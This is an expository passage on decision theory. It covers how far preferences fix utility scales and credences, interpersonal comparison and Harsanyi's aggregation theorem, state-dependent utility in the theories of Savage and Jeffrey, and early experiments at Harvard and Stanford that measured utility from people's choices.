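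Like utility, temperature has a zero point and a unit that we can choose freely. To make a Celsius scale on a mercury thermometer, we mark where the mercury stands in freezing water and in boiling water, label the marks 0 and 100, and space the other degrees evenly. On the Fahrenheit scale, the same marks are 32 and 212. The rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees. But whether a temperature is negative depends on the scale, since −5 degrees Celsius is 23 degrees Fahrenheit.

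*Preference* asks in an exercise whether the thermometer has a natural zero, since the tube could contain no mercury. A fair answer is that the temperature at which the tube empties depends on the size of its bulb. Nora's first scale similarly seemed to have a natural zero, because her utilities were chances of winning £1000 and no chance can be lower than zero. But if we had started with losing £100 as the worst outcome, winning nothing would have had a utility of 1/3. Physicists did eventually find an absolute zero of temperature, but they got it from thermodynamics. A natural zero for utility would likewise have to come from something other than preferences between lotteries, such as a feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

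### Expectations and strength of desire

In the uniqueness proof, we assumed that v, like u, ranks lotteries by its expectation. Without that assumption, many other functions fit Nora's preferences. For example, we can square the expected utility of each lottery over the three prizes. The sure £100 then gets 1 and the 20% ticket gets 0.8², or 0.64, so the £100 still comes first. The order changed in the table because we squared the prizes' utilities before averaging them. Squaring the averages preserves the order, since none of them is negative. Any increasing function of expected utility also fits her preferences.

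On the new scale, the three prizes have values 0, 1 and 16, so the step from £100 to £1000 is 15 times the step from nothing to £100. Someone might claim that these numbers give the true strengths of Nora's desires, and that she values a lottery by taking the square roots of its prizes' values, averaging them, and squaring the result. No choice between lotteries could refute this claim, since it predicts the same choices as the usual theory. We prefer 0, 1 and 4 for convenience, because they let us use a simple average.

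The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* says the utility is cardinal only because of its link with the probabilities in lotteries, and is "not cardinal utility in any other context". The mathematician Franz Alt had used a different kind of utility function, based on comparing changes, such as whether going from nothing to £100 is a bigger improvement than going from £100 to £1000. According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued in 1957 that nobody should read von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers as utilities of Alt's kind. The argument from the axioms to the expected utility rule also has a gap here. As *Preference* sets it out, the argument needs the premise that the function we construct is the person's true utility function, and someone who thinks Nora's true values are 0, 1 and 16 will reject it.

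### Adding up two people

The free choice of unit causes no problems when we consider only one person. But suppose a town can afford either a park or a library, and the council wants to pick the one with the higher total utility for Alice and Bob.

| | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |
| Bob, with his numbers doubled | 2 | 6 |
| New total | 6 | 7 |

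The park wins with Bob's original numbers and the library wins with the doubled ones, though both sets describe exactly the same preferences. Changing Bob's zero point wouldn't matter, because adding 100 to both of his numbers adds 100 to both totals. This is true only when both totals include the same people. If someone would be born only if the park were built, her utility would count only in the park's total, and the result would depend on her zero point as well as her unit.

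No preference determines how Alice's utility scale compares with Bob's. Yet *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) points out that people very often seem able to compare how strongly two people want something.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that under certain conditions society must add people's utilities. Broome states the conditions clearly. Each person's preferences conform to expected utility theory, and so do the preferences we attribute to society. Society's preferences must also respect agreement, which economists call the Pareto condition. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent, and if someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too. The utility of an outcome x for society then has the form that *On the stability of utilitarian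 aggregation* (2025) gives:

w(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + b

where each u belongs to one person, each a is a weight, and b is a constant.

Two coin tosses show why the theorem leads to addition. Suppose Alice and Bob can each end up with a utility of 0 or 1, and write W(1, 0) for society's utility when Alice has 1 and Bob has 0. In one toss, heads gives both of them 1 and tails gives both 0. In the other, heads gives Alice 1 and Bob 0, and tails does the reverse. Each toss is worth 0.5 to each of them, so they are both indifferent between the tosses, and society has to be indifferent too. As society also follows expected utility,

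½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1).

If we set W(0, 0) to 0, this becomes W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1). The value of Alice and Bob both having utility 1 is the value of only Alice having it plus the value of only Bob having it. The full proof extends this to other levels of utility and more people.

This leaves no extra value for equality. One toss is certain to leave Alice and Bob equal and the other unequal, yet the conditions require society to be indifferent between them. Harsanyi set out to connect attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality in this way, and Broome allows that the result seems, at least at first sight, to deny the value of equality. If Alice and Bob dislike inequality, we can include that dislike in their utilities, and they will no longer be indifferent between the tosses. But an egalitarian who thinks equality matters even when nobody minds its absence has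 to reject one of the conditions.

The conditions are also harder to meet than they look. Broome explains that even if people are allowed to have different credences, the proofs show that the conditions can hold only if everyone agrees about the probability of every event. Suppose Alice thinks rain is 80% likely and Bob thinks it is 20% likely. They make a bet that moves 1 unit of utility from Bob to Alice if it rains and from Alice to Bob if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so by the Pareto condition society should favour the bet. But a society that counts their units equally gains nothing from the bet, whether it rains or not.

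One way out is to require society to respect agreement about outcomes but not about uncertain prospects. This weaker condition does not imply the theorem, so society need not add utilities. Broome defended this approach earlier, but takes seriously the objection that people's preferences about almost any outcome, like their preferences about the swim, also depend on their beliefs.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* proves that if society nearly satisfies the Pareto condition, its utility is nearly a weighted sum. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* describes a setting where one of Harsanyi's axioms is strong enough to make von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility coincide with Alt's. Someone who agrees with Luce and Raiffa that these are different quantities may therefore distrust the axiom.

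Even if we accept all the conditions, the theorem doesn't settle the choice between the park and the library. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that Harsanyi does not identify the weights. Making the weights equal doesn't solve this, because equal weights on Bob's doubled numbers amount to counting his original numbers twice. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a version of the theorem for infinite populations. That version can't guarantee equal weights without giving a cardinal meaning to the scale of each person's utility.

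### Looking for a common unit

Luce and Raiffa thought that comparing two people's utilities would take some "outside thing" that both of them could measure, and they saw none. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to supply one. They count utilities as comparable if there is a change we can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences, such that t units of the change always add t to each person's utility. For example, if giving everyone £1 always adds 1 to each person's utility, they share the pound as a unit.

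The method can allow more than one unit. Suppose Alice has £10,000, Bob has £100,000, each cares only about having more money, and no risk is involved. We can represent their preferences by their wealth in pounds, with £1 as the unit. We can also use the logarithm of wealth, as Bernoulli did, and choose the unit so that doubling everyone's wealth adds 1 to each person's utility. If we move £5,000 from Bob to Alice, total utility measured in pounds stays the same. On the logarithmic scale, Alice gains 0.58 and Bob loses 0.07, so the total rises. Caradonna and Raines accept that when several units are available, the choice between them must rest on economic or moral considerations. They also don't claim that comparable utilities measure what people feel.

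If people rank lotteries by expected utility, several well-known ways of judging a society all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. One of these uses the 0 to 1 scale, which seems fair because it gives each person's worst alternative a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. But we still have to decide which alternatives to include. With only two, adding utilities on this scale is the same as counting votes. If the park and the library are the only options, and Alice and Bob prefer different ones, each option gets a total of 1 and the result is a tie.

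Peitler and Schlag borrow an example that shows the problem with scaling each person's utility from 0 to 1 over only the available plans. Four kindergarten children get 1001 toys each under plan x and 1000 under plan y. A fifth child has a fatal illness that plan y would cure, and dies under plan x. If we set the scale by these two plans, x has a total utility of 4 and y has 1. If we also include plans that nobody can carry out at present, in which one of the other four children dies, then losing one toy out of 1001 barely lowers a child's utility. Each child gets nearly 1 under y, so y's total is almost 5, while x's is still 4.

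They derive both versions from axioms. A planner who follows expected utility, satisfies the Pareto condition and treats people alike can't fully satisfy two other conditions: that people's preferences over unavailable alternatives make no difference, and that removing an option from the menu never changes how the planner ranks the rest. Relaxing the menu condition leads to a scale set by the options on the menu, while relaxing the condition about unavailable alternatives leads to a scale set by all possible alternatives. The kindergarten example seems a good reason to prefer the wider scale, though somebody then has to say what is possible.

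The wider scale still depends only on a person's best and worst alternatives. Suppose there are 100 alternatives. Dora likes 50 of them equally and dislikes the other 50 equally, so she assigns 1 to each of the first 50 and 0 to each of the rest. Eli loves one alternative, dreads another, and is nearly indifferent among the other 98, with half at 0.45 and half at 0.55. When they disagree about which of two alternatives among those 98 is better, the difference in utility is 1 for Dora and 0.1 for Eli, so it takes more than ten people like Eli to outweigh her.

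*Statistical normalization methods* develops this objection for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. She gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% to a form of utilitarianism on which no outcome is worse than ten billion lives of agony. Putting both theories on a 0 to 1 scale makes a lie as bad on the first as ten billion lives of agony on the second. It would then be wrong for her to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, which is hard to believe when she is nearly certain of a theory on which she should.

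*Statistical normalization methods* recommends a scale on which everyone's utilities have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. Dora's variance on the 0 to 1 scale is 0.25 and Eli's is about 0.0075. To make both equal to 1, we divide her utilities by 0.5 and his by 0.086. In an ordinary disagreement, she now has 2 at stake and he has 1.16, so two people like Eli can outvote her. The argument for this scale is that it gives everyone an equal say. The paper supports it with two proofs, but also shows that different assumptions lead to other scales.

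Equal variance requires a weight for each alternative, and preferences don't determine these weights. So far we have counted all 100 alternatives equally. Suppose Eli's two extreme alternatives carry 10% of the weight each and the rest share the remaining 80%. We then have to divide his utilities by about 0.23, which cuts his stake in an ordinary disagreement to 0.44. Dora's stake is still 2 if she likes one of those two extremes and dislikes the other. It now takes five people like Eli to outvote her, although nobody's preferences have changed.

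*Statistical normalization methods* proposes to take the weights from a person's most basic credences, the ones she would have before any evidence. These may differ between people, so the method needs a single set for everybody. The paper argues that this adds no new problem, since Broome's result already rules out coherent social preferences that satisfy the Pareto condition when people disagree about probabilities. That is a fair reply to the charge that equal variance is worse off than its rivals, but someone still has to choose the weights, and that choice can determine the outcome of the vote.

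A scale with an arbitrary element is easier to accept as part of a voting rule than as a measurement. A town may adopt equal variance or the 0 to 1 scale as a fair way to reach decisions without claiming that Alice and Bob really care equally, and the paper allows for this use.

A different weakness of a voting rule is that people can lie about their preferences. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no way of choosing the scales prevents this if it satisfies the Pareto condition and doesn't let one person decide. Suppose Alice's utilities for a park, a library and a car park are 1, 0.6 and 0 on the 0 to 1 scale, and Bob's are 0.5, 1 and 0. The library wins with a total of 1.6 to the park's 1.5. If Alice pretends to dislike the library as much as the car park, the library's total falls to 1 and the park wins.

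## When preferences fix less than a zero point and a unit

The method for finding Nora's utilities relied on chances that we quoted and she believed. Nobody can quote the walker a chance of rain that she must accept, so in Savage's theory an observer has to infer both her credences and her utilities from the same preferences. A change in the credences can then offset a change in the utilities.

### Trading credence against utility

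Suppose the forecast improves and the walker thinks rain is as likely as not. With her utilities of 8, 4 and 2, taking the umbrella is still worth 4, and leaving it is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. An observer who sees only her choices could instead assign her a credence of 2/3 in rain and 1/3 in fine weather, and multiply every utility in rain by 0.75 and every utility in fine weather by 1.5.

| | Rain (1/2) | Fine (1/2) | Expected utility | Rain (2/3) | Fine (1/3) | Expected utility |
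|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Leave it at home | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1.5 | 12 | 5 |

The expected utilities stay at 4 and 5, and those of every other act are unchanged too. This is because 2/3 × 0.75 and 1/3 × 1.5 both equal 1/2, so each outcome contributes as much to the sum as before. The two descriptions therefore fit exactly the same choices between acts.

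This works for any credences that give both states some chance. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives the general rule, which is to multiply each state's utilities by the old credence in that state divided by the new one. To describe the walker as 99% sure of rain, we multiply her utilities in rain by 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, and her utilities in fine weather by 0.5/0.01, or 50. We can also add the same number to all her utilities in one state. Adding 100 to each of her original utilities in rain raises the expected utility of every act by 50, so her choices don't show whether she likes rain.

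Two of Savage's axioms seem to prevent this, but they restrict only her preferences, which are the same under both descriptions. One requires that if she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers to have it in place of the other in any state she considers possible. The other requires that her choice between betting on rain and betting on fine weather doesn't depend on the prize. The new numbers make everything count for twice as much on a fine day, but she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both kinds of weather, and the step from encumbered to unencumbered is still twice the step from wet to encumbered.

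Savage gets a single answer only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, points out that Savage's axioms don't imply this assumption and that nobody can test it within his framework. It could easily be false. If the walker stays out for two hours on a fine day and one hour in the rain, she will be wet or encumbered for twice as long on a fine day. We could treat "wet for one hour" and "wet for two hours" as different outcomes, as we did with being wet in front of a colleague. But then neither outcome would occur in both kinds of weather, so we would have no outcome to hold constant unless she also ranked acts on which she walks for two hours in the rain.

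Watching her respond to news doesn't help us distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose the morning sky is dark, which is three times as likely before rain as before fine weather. A credence of 1/2 in rain then rises to 3/4, and a credence of 2/3 rises to 6/7. With the original utilities, taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it 3.5. With the rescaled ones, taking it is worth about 3.43 and leaving it 3. Each rescaled figure is 6/7 of the original, so both descriptions predict that she will now take the umbrella. Karni proves that the two descriptions give the same predictions whatever the news.

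Baccelli argues that Ramsey's ethically neutral propositions don't avoid this problem. Ramsey's test gives such a proposition a credence of 1/2, but the same change of scale can give it 1/3 or 2/3 instead. We can rule out these other credences only if we know that the prizes are worth the same whether or not the proposition is true. Ramsey's definition of ethical neutrality guarantees that, but Baccelli objects that no bet can show that a proposition meets the definition.

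### Dollars and yen

In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example in which the observer's choice of prizes changes the credences inferred from a person's preferences. Suppose tomorrow's exchange rate has two possible states, 100 or 200 yen to the dollar, and a woman is indifferent between winning $1 if the rate is 100 and winning $1 if it is 200.

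An observer who pays all prizes in dollars, and assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her at either rate, concludes that she gives each rate a credence of 1/2. Another observer pays in yen. He finds her indifferent between 100 yen if the rate is 100 and 200 yen if the rate is 200, since each prize is worth $1 when she gets it. If he assumes that her utility is proportional to the number of yen, whatever the rate, he has to conclude that she thinks a rate of 100 is twice as likely as a rate of 200, with credences of 2/3 and 1/3.

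Both observers correctly apply Savage's method to the agent's preferences, but they disagree about which acts are constant. The observer who uses yen treats "100 yen at either rate" as giving her the same outcome in both states, while the observer who uses dollars treats it as giving her $1 at a rate of 100 and 50 cents at a rate of 200. Measured in yen, a dollar counts for twice as much at a rate of 200 as at a rate of 100, just as everything counted for twice as much on the walker's fine day.

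To decide between the observers, we would have to know which prize is the same outcome at both exchange rates. Even if the woman shops in Tokyo, 100 yen may not be, because prices there may change with the exchange rate, and then 100 yen will buy more in one state than in the other. We could describe the outcomes as goods instead of money, but how much she enjoys a meal may depend on other things that differ between the states. If we split outcomes until they included everything she cares about, we would still have to know that an outcome in one state is exactly as good for her as an outcome in the other, and we can't learn that from her bets.

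Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011), in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, consider what this means for statisticians, who usually treat losses as plain numbers without a unit. Suppose one decision loses $3 if the exchange rate is 100 yen to the dollar and nothing if it is 200, while another loses nothing if the rate is 100 and $2 if it is 200. With credences of 1/2 in each rate, the expected losses are $1.50 and $1, so the second decision is better. In yen, the possible losses are 300 and 400, and the same credences give expected losses of 150 and 200, which reverses the ranking. Credences of 2/3 in the rate of 100 and 1/3 in the rate of 200 give expected losses of 200 and 133 yen, which restores the original ranking. A statistician who takes credences from an analysis in dollars and losses from an analysis in yen may therefore choose the wrong decision.

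### An archer who can miss on purpose

The economist Jacques Drèze found a way to separate credence from utility when people can influence the states they bet on. In Drèze (1987), *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, an archer is about to compete at the Olympics. He is indifferent between a $100 prize for winning, the same prize for losing, and the same prize if a coin lands heads. Drèze gives two reasons why the archer might not be indifferent if the prize were $100,000. Winning might turn him from a happy sports teacher into a rich maker of sports equipment, with a different attitude to money. He might also miss on purpose if losing paid $100,000.

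Economists call this kind of influence moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a generous fire policy may make a homeowner careless. Moral hazard makes credences harder to measure, but it also supplies evidence that the walker's choices couldn't. Suppose the archer has a credence of 1/2 in winning if he tries and 1/4 in winning if he shoots carelessly. An observer multiplies all the archer's utilities after a win by 0.75 and all those after a loss by 1.5. To keep the expected utilities the same when the archer tries, his credences in winning and losing must become 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 1. When he shoots carelessly, they must become (1/4)/0.75 = 1/3 and (3/4)/1.5 = 1/2. These add up to only 5/6, so they can't be his credences.

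No other rescaling works either. If we write x and y for 1 divided by each multiplier, we need x/2 + y/2 = 1 when he tries and x/4 + 3y/4 = 1 when he is careless. The only solution is x = y = 1, which leaves everything as it was. Baccelli proves more generally that no rescaling fits if the person can produce as many linearly independent sets of credences as there are states. Sets are linearly independent if we can't get any of them by multiplying the others by numbers and adding the results. With two states, any two different sets of credences are enough.

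Drèze uses the archer's preferences about when to toss a coin, so the observer needn't see how he shoots. Suppose the toss decides whether the archer gets a prize for winning or for losing. If he sees the coin before he shoots, he can try when the prize is for winning, which gives him a 1/2 chance of getting it, and be careless when it is for losing, which gives him a 3/4 chance. His chance averages 5/8. If the toss comes after the contest, his chance is 1/2 whatever he does. An archer who insists on the early toss therefore probably means to adjust his shooting to the coin, since he would have no reason to care about the timing if he couldn't influence the contest.

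Drèze assumes that nobody strictly prefers the late toss. This assumption and the usual axioms, including one that keeps utility independent of the state, imply that the archer has a utility function and a set of possible credences. They also imply that the archer values each bet by its expected utility under the credences in the set that are most favourable to that bet. Drèze extended the theory to state-dependent preferences in a longer work the same year.

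This remedy works only if people can influence the states in enough ways. It can reveal the archer's credence that he will win but not the walker's credence in rain. Drèze and Rustichini, in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, accept that observable choices don't identify credences when the states are beyond a person's influence, and suggest using hypothetical preferences. We might ask the walker whether, if a fair coin decided the weather, she would rather exchange "wet" for "dry but encumbered" in the rain or in fine weather. If she doesn't care, the exchange is worth the same to her in both. If she prefers to make it in fine weather, it is worth more to her then. But this method relies on what she tells us about a situation she can't face, whereas Savage had hoped to rely on choices.

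Even for the archer, the remedy requires assumptions that no bet can test. If the value of money after a win could also depend on which bet he had accepted, we could choose different multipliers for each bet, and his bets would again fail to fix his credences. Baccelli doubts that such dependence makes sense, but notes that excluding it is still an assumption. Drèze also assumes that shooting carelessly is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself. Baccelli (2019), *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, describes a further problem. Someone who can influence the states can bet exactly like an optimist who can't, and who evaluates each bet by whichever of several credences is most favorable to it.

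People who violate expected utility theory can provide similar evidence without having any influence. Suppose someone is unsure how likely rain is, considers several credences, and evaluates each bet using the credence that makes that bet look worst. Her credence then varies from bet to bet, as the archer's does, and a single rescaling may not fit all the bets. Baccelli concludes that it can be easier to identify the beliefs of such a person than those of someone who obeys Savage's axioms. But what we identify may be a mixture of her beliefs and her caution.

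### Choices before and after a medical test

Karni's remedy uses more evidence, because the observer sees a person choose an action and a bet together. For example, someone may adopt a diet to reduce the risk of a heart attack and also buy health insurance, which is a bet on their health. Karni allows for the diet being unpleasant in itself. These choices still don't fix the utilities, because an observer can rescale the utilities and then adjust the expected utility of each action to compensate.

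Suppose the diet is no burden, and a man's credence that he will fall ill is 1/4 if he diets and 1/2 if he doesn't. An observer halves all the man's utilities when ill and raises his credence in illness to 2/5 if he diets and 2/3 if he doesn't. The expected utilities are now too low, so the observer multiplies them by 1.25 with the diet and by 1.5 without it, perhaps claiming that the diet makes everything a little less enjoyable. The observer's description then fits all the man's choices.

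The man then takes a medical test, whose result is three times as likely if he is going to fall ill. His credences in illness rise to 1/2 with the diet and 3/4 without it, while those in the observer's description rise to 2/3 and 6/7. If the observer keeps the same corrections, the expected utilities he calculates are now 5/6 of the man's own with the diet and 6/7 without it. Suppose the man is indifferent between dieting with one insurance policy and not dieting with another, and each combination is worth 42 to him. The observer calculates 35 and 36, and wrongly predicts that the man will prefer not to diet. The man's choices can expose the wrong description because the factor depends on the action, whereas every expected utility changed by the same factor when the walker saw the dark sky.

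Karni proves that a person's credences are unique if the possible observations are varied enough and the person responds to them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences on new evidence. The observer needs to see the man's actions as well as his bets, see his choices both before and after the news, and know how likely each test result is if the man is ill and if he is healthy. The observer must also assume that the news changes only the man's credences. That is a strong assumption, because a frightening diagnosis may well change what the man wants to do with his money.

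Assigning someone the wrong credences can matter in practice. Karni gives an example in which one party designs a contract for an agent whose behaviour affects the result. The designer knows all the agent's initial preferences, and the agent follows Bayes' rule, but the designer assigns him the wrong credences and so writes a contract that doesn't give him the intended incentive.

### A third free choice in Jeffrey's theory

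Jeffrey's theory allows the same outcome to be worth different amounts in different states. "She gets wet and it rains" and "she gets wet and the weather is fine" are separate propositions, each with its own desirability. But preferences fix these desirabilities less tightly than they fix utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

Broome sets out the theorem in which Bolker described what is left open. If credences P and desirabilities U fit a person's preferences, then so do

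P′ = P(cU + d)

U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is greater than zero, which keeps propositions in the same order.
- cU(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that must be true, such as "it rains or it doesn't". This gives T a credence of 1.
- cU(A) + d is greater than zero for every proposition A, which keeps all the credences positive.

No other changes are possible. If c is zero, then d must be 1, so the credences stay the same and U′ is aU + b, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Otherwise the credences change as well.

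A football fan thinks her team is equally likely to lose, draw or win, and she assigns these outcomes desirabilities of −1, 0 and 1. If a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1, then ad − bc = 1. The desirability of T is the average of the three desirabilities, which is 0, so cU(T) + d = 1. The multiplier cU + d is 1/2 for a loss, 1 for a draw and 3/2 for a win, so all three conditions hold. The new credences are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the new desirabilities are −2, 0 and 2/3.

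| Proposition | Old credence | Old desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |
| Loses or draws | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| Draws | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Loses or wins | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Draws or wins | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| Wins | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

We can check "draws or wins" with Jeffrey's averaging rule. The new numbers give (1/3 × 0 + 1/2 × 2/3)/(5/6) = 2/5, which agrees with the formula for U′. All the propositions keep their order, including the tie between "draws" and "loses or wins". But ratios of differences change. The step from losing to drawing was equal to the step from drawing to winning, and is now three times as large.

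The fan's indifference shows how this can happen. She is as happy to learn that the match won't be a draw as to learn that it will be. This could be because a loss is as bad as a win is good and the two are equally likely, or because a loss is three times as bad as a win is good and a win is three times as likely as a loss. A coin toss between a loss and a win would distinguish the two explanations. With the old numbers, the toss is worth 0, the same as a draw. With the new ones, it is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2/3 = −2/3, so she would prefer a draw. But Jeffrey's theory does without such gambles, and Bolker and Jeffrey say this is why it fixes less.

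The rescaling works for longer disjunctions too. When no two propositions can both be true, the credence of their disjunction is the sum of their credences, and the product of credence and desirability adds in the same way. The new credence P′ is c times the old product plus d times the old credence, and the new product is a times the old product plus b times the old credence, so both of these add in the same way too. Dividing the new product by the new credence therefore gives any disjunction of such propositions a desirability that is the average of its disjuncts' new desirabilities, weighted by their new credences.

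The preferences still fix some facts about belief. Two equally desirable propositions have the same multiplier, so the ratio of their credences can't change. Any proposition exactly as good as T, such as the draw, keeps its credence. But if nothing is worse for the fan than losing or better than winning, we can choose any c between −1 and 1 while keeping the other three numbers the same. Her credence in a win is then (1 + c)/3, which can be anything between 0 and 2/3, so her preferences don't determine whether she thinks a win is more likely than a loss.

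### What would make the credences unique

One condition that fixes the credences is that desirability has no upper or lower limit. With c = 1/2 and d = 1, a proposition of desirability −2 would have a new credence of zero, and anything worse would have a negative one. If c is 1/1000, the same thing happens at −1000. A negative c causes the trouble at the other end, so that c = −1/1000 fails at 1000. If there are propositions of every desirability, however high or low, then c must be zero, and the only freedom left is the choice of zero point and unit. (Whether anyone's utilities are like this is a separate question.)

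If desirabilities are unlimited in only one direction, preferences still don't fix them up to a choice of zero point and unit. Suppose no desirability is below −1 but there is no upper limit. With c = 1/2, a desirability of 10 becomes 10/6, or about 1.67, 1000 becomes about 1.996, and no proposition reaches 2. Both scales represent the same preferences, so Broome concludes that unbounded desirabilities need not mean that anything is extremely desirable.

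It is hard to say which preferences require a utility scale that is unbounded in both directions. Such preferences cannot have a best or worst proposition, but Broome notes that some preferences that fit a bounded scale have neither as well. He finds Jeffrey's own condition hard to grasp intuitively. Mongin and Baccelli object that requiring an unbounded scale is artificial, and that a theory based on preferences should state its conditions in terms of preferences.

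In 1999 the philosopher James Joyce proposed using comparisons of belief as well as preferences, an idea Jeffrey had considered earlier. A person ranks propositions both by which she would rather have true and by which she thinks more likely, and a further condition makes the two rankings fit together. According to Mongin and Baccelli, this approach makes the credences unique and leaves only the zero point and unit of desirability free. For the football fan, one comparison is enough. If she thinks a win and a loss are equally likely, then (1 + c)/3 must equal (1 − c)/3, so c is zero.

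Mongin and Baccelli think this has a theoretical drawback, because the main tradition in decision theory derives credences from preferences alone. Joyce accepts the drawback, since he denies that the rules for rational belief rest on the rules for rational desire. His position seems reasonable here, because people have opinions about which of two things is more likely, and the fan can report hers without first comparing how much she wants each result. But someone who shares Savage's distrust of introspection will want to check her report against bets on a win and on a loss. Those bets show which result she thinks is more likely only if the prize is worth the same to her after either one.

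The looseness also affects arguments that use Jeffrey's theory. Mongin and Baccelli object that Bradley writes Savage's formula with Jeffrey's credences and desirabilities, though a permitted change in both doesn't preserve the formula. They add that Joyce's version of the theory would solve this, if Bradley accepts its drawbacks. Broome shows that Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's utilities also needs stronger assumptions in Jeffrey's theory. These include that everyone's desirabilities are unbounded above and below, and that for any proposition and any person, some proposition is equally good for that person and ranked level with T by everyone else. Broome finds cases without these assumptions in which society and its members have coherent preferences and society satisfies the Pareto condition, but no permitted choice of scales makes society's utility the sum of its members' utilities.

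## Measuring utility from choices

To find Nora's utilities, we assumed that when she was told a chance was 25%, she treated it as 25%. Experimenters who use the method on real people have to make the same assumption or find a way to avoid it. They also have to decide when someone counts as indifferent, and check that the resulting numbers fit the person's other choices.

### Poker dice at Harvard

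Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, reported the first attempt to derive a utility scale from people's choices with real money. Their subjects, ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard, each received $1 at the start of each session. A subject saw a poker hand, such as a pair of sixes, and could bet 5 cents that he would beat it with a roll of five dice. He knew the odds, and the prizes ran from 2.5 cents to $5.07.

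People don't always give the same answer to the same offer, so Mosteller and Nogee repeated the offers and counted a man as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. They gave not betting a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents a utility of −1. If a man has a chance p of winning and is indifferent, then p·u(prize) − (1 − p) = 0, so the prize has a utility of (1 − p)/p. The prize that made him indifferent therefore had a utility of 2 if he could beat the hand one time in three, and 101 if he could beat it about one time in a hundred.

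The method gave a curve for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. Moscati reports in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that the students tended to be risk averse and the Guardsmen to seek risk. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices in a harder game with two hands and two prizes, and admitted that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped". The curves show only that the Guardsmen were more willing to gamble. They don't support Mosteller's view, reported in the Harvard Crimson, that a dollar meant more to the Guardsmen than to the students, because each man's curve has its own unit.

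### Nonsense syllables at Stanford

At Stanford in 1954, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes tried to improve on the Harvard experiment. Their report, *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955), which was the basis for their 1957 book, criticised the Harvard design on three points. Almost every choice was between betting and not betting, so a liking or dislike for gambling itself would distort every utility measured. Mosteller and Nogee had also assumed that a subject's credence in winning matched the odds on his card. And they had not used further choices to check systematically that the scale was cardinal.

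Davidson and colleagues recruited 19 male students who had answered an advertisement for dull work, such as stapling, at $1 an hour. When a student arrived, they offered him the chance to gamble with his $2 wages for two hours instead. If he lost everything early, he would have to staple for the remaining time without pay. (They had privately promised the employment office that nobody would average less than $2 a session.)

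The experimenters needed an event to which each student gave a credence of 1/2. A coin was unsuitable because most students in the pilot study preferred to bet on one particular side. The experimenters instead had dice made with the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, and students would switch sides on these for an extra cent. The result of a roll was therefore close to the ethically neutral proposition that Ramsey's method requires.

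With even chances, two bets are equally good if the utilities of their prizes have the same sum. The experimenters assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and a utility of 1 to winning 6 cents. They then looked for a loss c such that an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing c was as good as losing 4 cents for certain. Since 1 + u(c) = 2 × (−1), that loss has a utility of −3. They used further choices, all between two bets, to find the amounts with utilities of 3, −5 and 5. As one check, an even chance of the amounts with utilities of 1 and −5 had to be as good as an even chance of those with utilities of −1 and −3, because both pairs add up to −4.

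Fifteen of the 19 students passed the checks, within the method's margin of error. Two of the others disliked gambling with their pay, and two were tense and commented on their own lack of system. One of the 15 preferred an even chance of losing 4 cents or winning 18 to an even chance of winning 6 cents or 11, although the first bet pays 7 cents on average and the second 8.5. Such departures from the averages were common. The experimenters located each amount only to within a range of a few cents, and only 20 of the 60 ranges included the figure for someone who values every cent equally. According to Moscati, ten students sought risk over wins and avoided it over losses, two did the reverse, and three had roughly straight utility curves.

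The experimenters measured eight of the students again, two of them twice, after a few days to several weeks. In 42 of 48 comparisons, the new range for an amount overlapped the old one, and in 23 the two ranges were identical. One student, who had some difficulty with English, accounted for four of the six comparisons in which the ranges did not overlap.

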